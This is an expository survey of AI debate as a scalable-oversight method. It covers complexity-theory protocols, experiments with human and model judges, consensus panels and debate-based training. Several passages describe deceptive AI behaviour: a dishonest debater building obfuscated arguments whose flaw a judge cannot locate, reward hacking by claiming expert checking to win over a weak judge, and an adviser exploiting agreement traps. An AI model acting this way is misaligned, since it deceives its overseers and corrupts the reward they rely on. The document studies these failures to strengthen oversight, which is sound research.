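The theoretical case for debate concerns reasoning and comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Many harder problems seem to need twice as many steps for every symbol added to the question, which soon becomes too many to carry out.

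The problems such a judge can solve alone, like sorting a list, form the class P. With one adviser who can supply a proof, the judge can also verify solutions to problems in the class NP. For example, the judge may be unable to complete a very large sudoku but can easily check a completed grid, so the adviser's motives don't matter. If the puzzle has no solution, though, the adviser may have no short proof of that.

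Now suppose the question is whether the first player in a long board game can force a win. A list of winning moves proves nothing, because the opponent could have replied differently. The judge can instead let Alice play first and Bob second, and see who wins. With a single exchange, in which Alice says *x* and Bob replies *y*, Alice is right about question *q* if

$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

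In words, there is something she can say that convinces the judge for every reply Bob could make. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

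The result assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater always finds the best available statement, taking into account every possible reply, however much computing that requires. Without this assumption, the outcome of one debate proves little, because a debater can win from a losing position if the opponent blunders, as in chess. The judge must also apply *H* without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

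Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that a judge who can put random questions to a single adviser can also verify any problem in PSPACE. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this method needs a mathematically precise definition of a correct answer. It fails in general if some steps depend on human judgement, which the parties can consult but can't analyse like a piece of code. Making two advisers compete avoids this problem.

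### Finding one wrong step in a million

Suppose Alice says the closing balance of an account with a million entries is 8,412, and Bob says it is 8,312. The judge has the ledger but only enough time to check one entry.

Alice first has to state the balance halfway through. She says 3,950 and Bob agrees, so the error must be in the second half. She then states the balance after 750,000 entries, which Bob disputes, so they turn to the entries between 500,000 and 750,000. Each round halves the disputed stretch, and they always agree on the balance at its start but not at its end. Twenty rounds are enough to reach a single entry, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, which is more than the million entries in the ledger.

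They finally agree that the balance was 5,020 before entry 731,204. Alice says it was 5,070 afterwards, and Bob says 4,970. The judge looks up the entry, sees that 50 was paid out, and rules against Alice. If she had stated every balance correctly, any objection from Bob would have led to an entry she had added correctly, and he would have lost.

Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for simulations and for counting the prime numbers below a huge limit. When counting primes, the judge only has to add and subtract Alice's counts and, at the end, test whether a single number is prime. Each step must always give the same result, or two honest debaters could disagree about a midpoint.

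The judge examines only the points on which the debaters disagree. In the ledger dispute, the disagreement leads the judge to the one entry worth checking. The judge doesn't check the other 999,999 entries, and may never find out if Bob accepts a false midpoint. In the Trento experiment with two competing senders, by contrast, receivers guessed no better than chance when the reports conflicted, because they couldn't trace the conflict to anything they could check.

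### How this differs from advice between people

Unlike the client in the savings example, who lacked a fact that her adviser had, the judge in the ledger dispute has all the facts and lacks only the time to add them up. Standard economic models have no role for advice that helps people reason from facts they already have, because these models assume that people immediately see everything that follows from what they know.

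The designer of a debate also sets the debaters' rewards and makes them exactly opposed, whereas a broker's client has to take the broker's commission as given and work out how it affects the advice. Exactly opposite biases prevented the client from learning the truth in the model of two advisers on stocks and foreign investments, but they do no harm in the ledger dispute, because the judge doesn't have to believe either debater. The designer controls only the rewards, though, and a trained system could still end up with other aims.

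Finally, the judge can check some of what the debaters say. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Such a debate would be cheap talk from two senders with opposite interests.

Letting a judge check even a little can make other statements credible. In a game that Irving and colleagues designed for people, two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may show the judge one pixel of it. Alice says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If the spot weren't green, Bob could win by revealing it, so if he doesn't, the judge can infer that it is green. Bob might say that it is a blade of grass, and Alice could answer that there would then also be green above or below it. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult when they played informally, but they did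 not run a formal experiment.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the ledger dispute, Bob knew which half was wrong because he could do the sums himself. A judge can't always check an argument this way. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges and changed the rules to fix several problems. But they found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The paper offered no solution to these obfuscated arguments.

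*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail an example that uses prime numbers. Suppose *x* is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Nobody knows a practical way to find them, and RSA encryption relies on this.

Alice nevertheless claims that *x* is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without finding a factor. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picks into ten again, and so on until they reach a single number, which almost certainly doesn't divide *x*. The judge confirms that it doesn't, and Alice wins.

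In this example, the judge could run the quick test too. In other cases, Bob may have good reason to think an argument is wrong but nothing the judge can check. The judge can't just believe him when he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any sound argument.

The PSPACE result doesn't account for this problem because it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power and could therefore find the factors. In a debate between real systems of similar ability, one can easily make an obfuscated argument that the other finds practically impossible to refute.

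### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step in a form that a person could check. Bob can find any flaw by going through the steps one at a time. A million steps would take him a million checks, which is feasible for a machine. He then names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

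Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can then always win with little more effort than the computation takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. Each side can also question a fresh copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the earlier messages, which makes it harder for a dishonest debater to keep its story consistent.

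They also cover human judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one for a methodological flaw. She has to predict what share of people would see a clear flaw in it, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to her prediction.

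Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long computation, so the proof needs a limit on their effect. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K*δ, for some number *K*. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*². In the worst case, *K* is roughly as large as the number of steps, and the debate saves no human judgements. Even when *K* is 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, which is far from practical, although a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

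The main difficulty is how much Alice has to write. A system that produces software would have to explain why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that reasoning that is short for an AI system may be far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. It would be better for the debaters to expand only the disputed part, as in the ledger example, but that would let Alice obfuscate again.

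### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, again divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She divides that subclaim in turn, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge. If she is right, she gains in proportion to the size of his error.

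Suppose Alice's argument works only if all ten of its parts are true, but one is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each part has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because he expects exactly one part to be false. If Alice picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can therefore counter the argument without finding the flaw, as long as Alice can't improve on his estimates.

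A dishonest Bob can try the same thing against a sound argument. If all ten parts are true and he gives each one 90%, he is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only ten percentage points on each part. If Alice then divides one of those parts into ten smaller ones, he may be off by only one point on each of those, so an honest Alice would gain very little by correcting him.

The protocol therefore raises the reward at each level by a factor ρ, which is enough if Bob's error can't shrink faster than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if

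$$P(\text{conclusion wrong})\le\rho\,\varepsilon \quad\text{whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most } \varepsilon$$

An argument that needs all ten of its parts has a ρ of 10. Suppose instead that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is just under 4. If only 50 papers supported the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and ρ would be 50.

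They prove that, under these rules, an honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum payoff, whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim herself. They also prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff low with effort comparable to hers, even if her arguments are unstable and obfuscated. Alice loses when no stable argument exists for a true claim. They regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol can't distinguish an unstable argument for a true claim from an obfuscated lie.

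"Comparable" effort can still be very large, because the bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99 papers. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice is also small. With ten levels and a ρ of 4, it is about one four-millionth of the largest reward available in the final round, which would be a very faint training signal.

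The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions, and only if Bob can adapt his strategy to hers. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge needs to read. Any computation can be broken down into logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. In their protocol, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the output of that gate and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* gates, the number of bits the judge reads is at most

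$$\log_2 s+3$$

For a million gates, this is 23 bits. Twenty of them are Bob's pointer, which contains the same information as his 20 choices of a half in the ledger dispute. But Alice now has to write down a million results instead of about 20 balances.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge can't read much less than this. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge has to read about 20 bits, because with fewer, some parts of the question would go unread in every possible debate. They show that for every problem in PSPACE, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, if Alice and Bob may prepare separately for questions of each length.

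They conclude that about 20 bits are enough for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That is somewhat optimistic, because in their formula the number of bits grows with the size of the computation. A computation with a billion billion gates would need 63 bits, which is still very few.

The results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they don't address obfuscated arguments. They also count bits, which may be a poor measure of a person's time. Checking a logic gate takes a moment, but someone judging one sentence of a legal contract may need to read several pages around it.

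### Checking a random part of the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a later protocol that is simpler to carry out. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random, and they debate it in the same way until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

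In the 99-paper example, Bob picks one of the 66 papers that Alice says support her claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of them must be wrong, so he has at least a 26% chance of picking a wrong one, even if he has no idea which ones they are. When Alice says that a huge number has no factor in any of ten ranges, one mistake overturns her conclusion. If the rules allow a ρ of at most 4, she loses immediately.

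For other arguments, Bob calculates how often to pick each subclaim. He gives subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ so that any set *B* of mistakes that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible:

$$\rho=\min\sum_i t_i\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every such } B$$

If he picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, he finds a mistake with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers has weight 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Mathematicians call ρ the fractional block sensitivity, and Li and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the stability condition in prover-estimator debate. The new protocol therefore works for the same problems.

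Its guarantees are stronger, however. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, for every question and not just on average. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins. If her original answer is false, she loses a *d*-level debate with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*.

A single debate will therefore often miss a lie. Suppose every claim rests on 99 subclaims, as in the example, and the debate has five levels. A false answer is sure to lose only about one debate in 900, so catching it with 95% probability takes about 2,600 debates. That is still far less work than checking all 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) final claims.

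The protocol assumes that the final human judgements are correct. If the judge wrongly rejected one true claim in 1,000, an honest Alice would lose almost as often as a dishonest one is guaranteed to, so the judge would have to recheck every loss carefully. All the parties must also agree in advance on a rule, such as majority vote, for how the subclaims determine the conclusion.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do much better. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every level, the number of human judgements needed to find a flaw is roughly proportional to ρ*ᵈ*, even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. Further progress would require knowing something about how human judgement works, and they think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like computer code.

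With these extra assumptions, the judge may not even need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols with a single adviser for computations that depend on outside judgements. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the conclusion would survive errors in a small share of the judgements, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is similar to stability and could hold for a large review of published studies. There is no obvious reason to expect human judgements to follow a simple algebraic pattern.

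## Do judges decide better after an AI debate?

The proofs about debate assume that the judge gets the final step right, so experiments are needed to test whether real judges can use a debate. Researchers take questions with known answers and choose a judge who would often get them wrong, either because the debaters have read a text that the judge can't see or because the judge knows less about the subject. The researchers then compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy without help.

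Debate studies often add a third condition, consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge can usually question it. The assigned answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. A capable system that chose its own side would usually argue for the correct answer, so consultancy with an assigned side is a fairly easy baseline for debate to beat. Doing better than a judge who has no help is a harder test.

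### Early results, 2022 to 2024

The early experiments mostly used questions about long passages that the judge could not read in full. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not make judges more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used longer debates between people. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy.

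Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% without help to 88%, and that of model judges from 48% to 76%. The debaters could quote the passage hidden from the judge, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. This was verifiable disclosure, in the terms used for human advisers. Part of the gain came from facts that the judge did not otherwise have.

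Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage in some of the tests for *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). The judge was a weaker model but saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy but did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question unaided. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Ethan Elasky and colleagues, offers the explanation that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones.

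### Judges who already have an opinion

None of these experiments recorded what each judge believed before the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked every judge for an answer before and after the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific developments that most people know little about. They recruited about 690 people online and kept the answers of 507.

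Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up. In the main condition, the judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and answered the specific question again.

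The design controls for prior knowledge. The judges' first answers show what they would have said without help, and about half of the judges in each condition held the right general belief. Each judge saw only one debate, so they could not learn from earlier ones. The debaters did not know what the judge believed.

Among the 92 judges in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among the 80 judges who questioned a consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the false statements were written to sound plausible, and finished only moderately above 50%.

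Two other groups also judged a debate alone before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points before the discussion. Across all three groups, with 324 judges in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the headline sixteen.

Even ten points is more than we would expect from the theory of cheap talk. These judges had no text to consult, so they could not verify quotations. In one debate, a debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and its opponent replied that nobody had achieved reliable supersonic flight. A judge who had never heard of Concorde would have had only these two conflicting claims. Judges presumably used what they already knew to decide which claim was more plausible.

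After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 judges about a different statement on the same general topic. The judges were right 58.4% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections carry over to related questions. That is possible, but the interval is also consistent with guessing.

### Controversial claims about COVID-19

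*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed 121 factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim over three rounds, one arguing for it and the other against. Both cited sources, and the judge could question them. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued one side.

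Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points each. The benefits the paper reports, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the gaps between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. The mainstream gap is large partly because consultancy lowered those judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. Sceptics improved by five points under consultancy, and their 4.7-point gap could be due to chance.

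In consultancy sessions, judges switched answers about 60% of the time when the consultant argued against their first answer, compared with about 14% when the consultant argued for it. This resembles the finding that communication training helped wives mainly where they and their husbands disagreed. Consultants who argued against the judge's first answer corrected 75% of the judges who had been wrong, but also misled 51% of those who had been right.

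Only 68 people took part, each judging several claims, so the 896 sessions are weaker evidence than 896 separate judges would provide. The judges could also have improved with practice.

### Correcting wrong answers and protecting right ones

Only judges who start with the wrong answer can improve, while those who start with the right one can be misled. The published percentages of both studies make it possible to work out how often each group switched:

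| Study and condition | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate (three groups) | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

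Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges' mistakes, but it misled far fewer of the judges who were right to begin with. When a consultant argues for a false answer, nobody contradicts it, whereas in a debate the judge also hears the case for the answer they already had.

Debate still overturned about one right answer in six or seven, so whether it helps depends on how good the judge was beforehand. Let *a* be the share of judges who start out right, *c* the share of wrong judges whom the debate corrects, and *m* the share of right judges whom it misleads. The change in accuracy is

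$$(1-a)\,c-a\,m$$

which is zero when *a* equals *c*/(*c* + *m*). At the rates in the table, that break-even point is 69% in the study by Carro and colleagues and 75% in the one by Rahman and colleagues. Judges who started out more accurate than that would lose from a debate if they switched at the same rates. They might not, since someone who knows the answer should be harder to mislead than someone who guessed it.

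The calculation also gives equal weight to both kinds of switch. Suppose a debate persuades a judge to approve a program they correctly thought was unsafe. If that does twice as much harm as a correction does good, the break-even points fall to 52% and 60%. The judges in the COVID-19 study started at 63%, so with that weighting the debates did slightly more harm than good.

### Confidence

One way to limit the damage would be to act only on verdicts the judge is sure of. In Carro and colleagues' main debate and human discussion groups, 61% of answers after the debate were right. Among answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but only 28% of all answers were that confident.

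Judges' confidence is a worse guide to their accuracy after consultancy than after debate. Confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, while accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68. Rahman and colleagues measured the same problem with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and what turned out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is clearly worse.

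Confident judges were also harder to correct. In the COVID-19 study, debate corrected 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence and 33% of those held with high confidence. Carro and colleagues found a gain about four points larger among less confident judges, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### When the judge is a language model

People are slow and expensive judges, so developers would like to use models instead. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. Three were small open-source models, much weaker than the debaters, and five were commercial models closer to the debaters in ability:

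| Judge | Accuracy before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| People (main condition) | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. As the paper's title claims, most of the models did not improve, but nearly all of them still ended up more accurate than the people. Their training data probably included many of the facts, so the debate gave them little new information.

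GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85% accuracy, but debate helped GPT-5.2 and hurt Claude, so starting accuracy does not fully explain the effect of debate. Debate corrected 13 of GPT-5.2's 30 wrong answers and overturned 2 of its 168 right ones. It corrected 5 of Claude's 28 wrong answers and overturned 17 of its 162 right ones. At those rates, the break-even point is 97% for GPT-5.2 and 63% for Claude, and debate lowers the accuracy of a judge that starts above its break-even point.

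The small models had a cruder problem, a bias towards whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. Llama's figures were 83% and 42%. Averaging over both orders hides this bias, and a designer who tested only one order could conclude that debate works well or that it fails badly, depending on the order.

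Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold a false general belief so that they would start out wrong. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. These results are hard to interpret because the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. The results may mostly show how each model handles conflicting instructions.

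Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about model judges. They had GPT-4o play their human participants, giving it their age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs. After debates, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without such a description. It is unclear why playing a particular person would make a model more accurate, and in the later study, models with an assigned belief did no better than people.

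Both studies asked factual questions. Carro and colleagues also wrote their statements themselves, and no specialist checked them. Neither study tests the case that matters most for the theory, where the judge has to find one bad step in a long chain of reasoning.

### Letting the experts change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) focus more on reasoning in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They had two strong models independently answer expert-level multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, then kept the 620 cases in which the models disagreed and one of them was right. A much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 4B, then chose an answer.

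In the debate condition, each expert defended its first answer for up to five turns. In the alternative, which Jiang and colleagues call disagreement resolution, both experts were asked to find the right answer. At each turn they looked for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. In a further condition, double consultancy, the judge saw both experts' arguments, but the experts did not respond to each other.

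| What the judge saw | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Both experts' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution, in which judges saw the experts' separate arguments instead of a debate, beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, experts and benchmark. One of the two experts was always right, so a judge who picked between their answers by tossing a coin would score 50%. The weak judges' rise from 19.6% to 49.2% with debate therefore came from being given the two candidate answers. On average, the debates didn't help them choose between the two.

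The judge contributed very little to the success of the collaborative method, whose accuracy was in effect the experts' own. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 cases out of 607. A judge who ignored the discussion and always chose the expert with the better record would have scored about 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution achieved.

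The averages also combine very different results from the two pairs of experts. After GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking discussed the questions, the judge was right 67.6% of the time, which is better than the stronger of them would have done alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judge was right 56.5% of the time, which is worse than the stronger of that pair would have done alone. GPT-4o changed its answer in most of the recorded turns, and 36% of those changes were from the right answer to the wrong one. On the hardest benchmark, the judge was right about 38% of the time after that pair's discussions, compared with 57% when it read their arguments separately.

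Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are trying to find the truth, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both settle on the wrong answer. An adviser with its own aims could easily exploit this, since it would only have to persuade the other expert. Debate keeps somebody arguing for the right answer until the end, which stronger judges can use. When Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different ability, disagreement resolution was about six points better than debate for the weakest and about three points worse for the others. A training experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that a weak judge may still gain from a longer debate.

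### Panels that argue towards consensus

Many papers use "debate" for a different setup, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. No model is assigned a side and there is no separate judge, so the models that advise also decide. The results of these papers therefore provide little evidence about whether a weaker judge can learn from two opponents.

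Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, studied a panel of this kind with seven models from seven companies, which had to decide whether short programs were correct. They first voted without seeing each other's answers. In each of three later rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts and a short extract of the reasons. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict throughout, the results were:

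| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 39.5% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 92.4% |

One round of discussion removed most of the disagreement and corrected two verdicts. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs. At least one model had dissented on 16 of those, which would have warned anyone reading the votes that the verdict might be wrong. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and no model dissented on any of them.

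Little of the rise in unanimity came from the models persuading each other with reasons. Shu got about 80% of the rise just by asking the models to look again, without showing them any other verdicts, and about 92% by showing them the real verdicts without reasons. Adding the reasons raised unanimity by only about four more percentage points. Random verdicts also pulled the models towards whichever answer appeared to be in the majority.

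When the models disagree less, an outside check is less likely to change the panel's verdict. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its test cases and let the result replace one model's vote. With seven voters, a single replacement can change the outcome only if the vote is four to three. Before the discussion, 8 of 2,037 replacements changed the outcome, each time correcting a mistake. After one round of discussion, none did. The effect was small even before the discussion, partly because the 291 programs are the easier ones. The models often failed to give a readable verdict on contested programs, and Shu had to leave those out.

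Carro and colleagues found a similar problem when panels of model judges discussed a debate they had all read. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58% to 64%, for panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models. But those judges were also assigned different personalities, so the mixture of models may not explain the improvement.

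Discussion did not make people more accurate either. Judges in the human groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading a debate and 62.2% after discussing it for a few minutes, though their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Counting votes worked better. Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority of their separate answers. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more.

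## What happens when models are trained on the outcome of debates?

Most debate experiments so far have not updated the debaters between debates, so a misjudged debate led to only one wrong answer. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, in which the judge's verdict is the reward and the model learns to give more answers like the winning ones. Any weakness in the judge then affects what the model learns.

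Suppose a judge accepts 70% of ordinary solutions but 90% of those that claim an expert has checked the work. At first, only 1% of the model's solutions make this claim. If each round of training scales the share of each kind of solution in proportion to its average reward, more than half of the solutions will make the claim after 19 rounds, even if they are no more accurate than the rest. In that case the model is reward hacking, which means earning more reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is assigned, without doing the task better.

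In cheap talk theory, the client would know that the adviser now made this claim about nearly everything, and would discount it. The judge model in these experiments doesn't learn during training, so the same claim can keep misleading it.

### One step of training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, uses a typical training loop. A single model plays both Alice and Bob, with different instructions. Alice gets a maths problem, reasons in private and writes a solution. Bob reads the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a critique. A weaker model then judges whether Alice's final answer is right, without seeing the answer key.

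The judge votes eight times because its votes can vary. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, *r*, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. For each of many problems, the system generates several versions of one player's turn, completes the debate from each, and adjusts the model to make the versions that earn higher rewards more likely. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's only purpose is to make her reward more accurate.

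### Training debaters and consultants

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave the first evidence that training models to win debates can help a judge, after an attempt in 2023 found no significant gain. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Each debater defended an assigned answer and could quote from the story. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer.

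The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo. It originally agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time, so the researchers first trained it on human verdicts. Debate training then raised the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Training the same model as a consultant raised the share of cases it won from 36% to 50% but did not make the judge more accurate.

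After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the stories, while the consultant quoted about 70% fewer, though this fall was barely significant. Nearly everything the consultant quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debater's improvement also carried over better to a judge it had not trained with. A consultant has less reason to find better evidence, because the judge never sees a stronger case for the other side.

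Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after reading two consultants' cases side by side, and 68% after hearing one consultant. They were just as accurate when each debater spoke only once and could not reply. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the debaters could not choose which answer to defend, so training could improve only their arguments.

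### How accurate is the reward?

A developer can test how often verdicts are right before using them as rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, did this without training any models. A stronger model proposed a solution, a copy of that model acted as critic, and a weaker model that saw the whole task judged whether the solution was right. The critic could agree with the proposer, and in consultancy the proposer defended its own answer instead of an assigned one.

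The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added maths problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers. If 60% of answers are right, a judge who accepts them all is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.375.

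| Task | Stronger model / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
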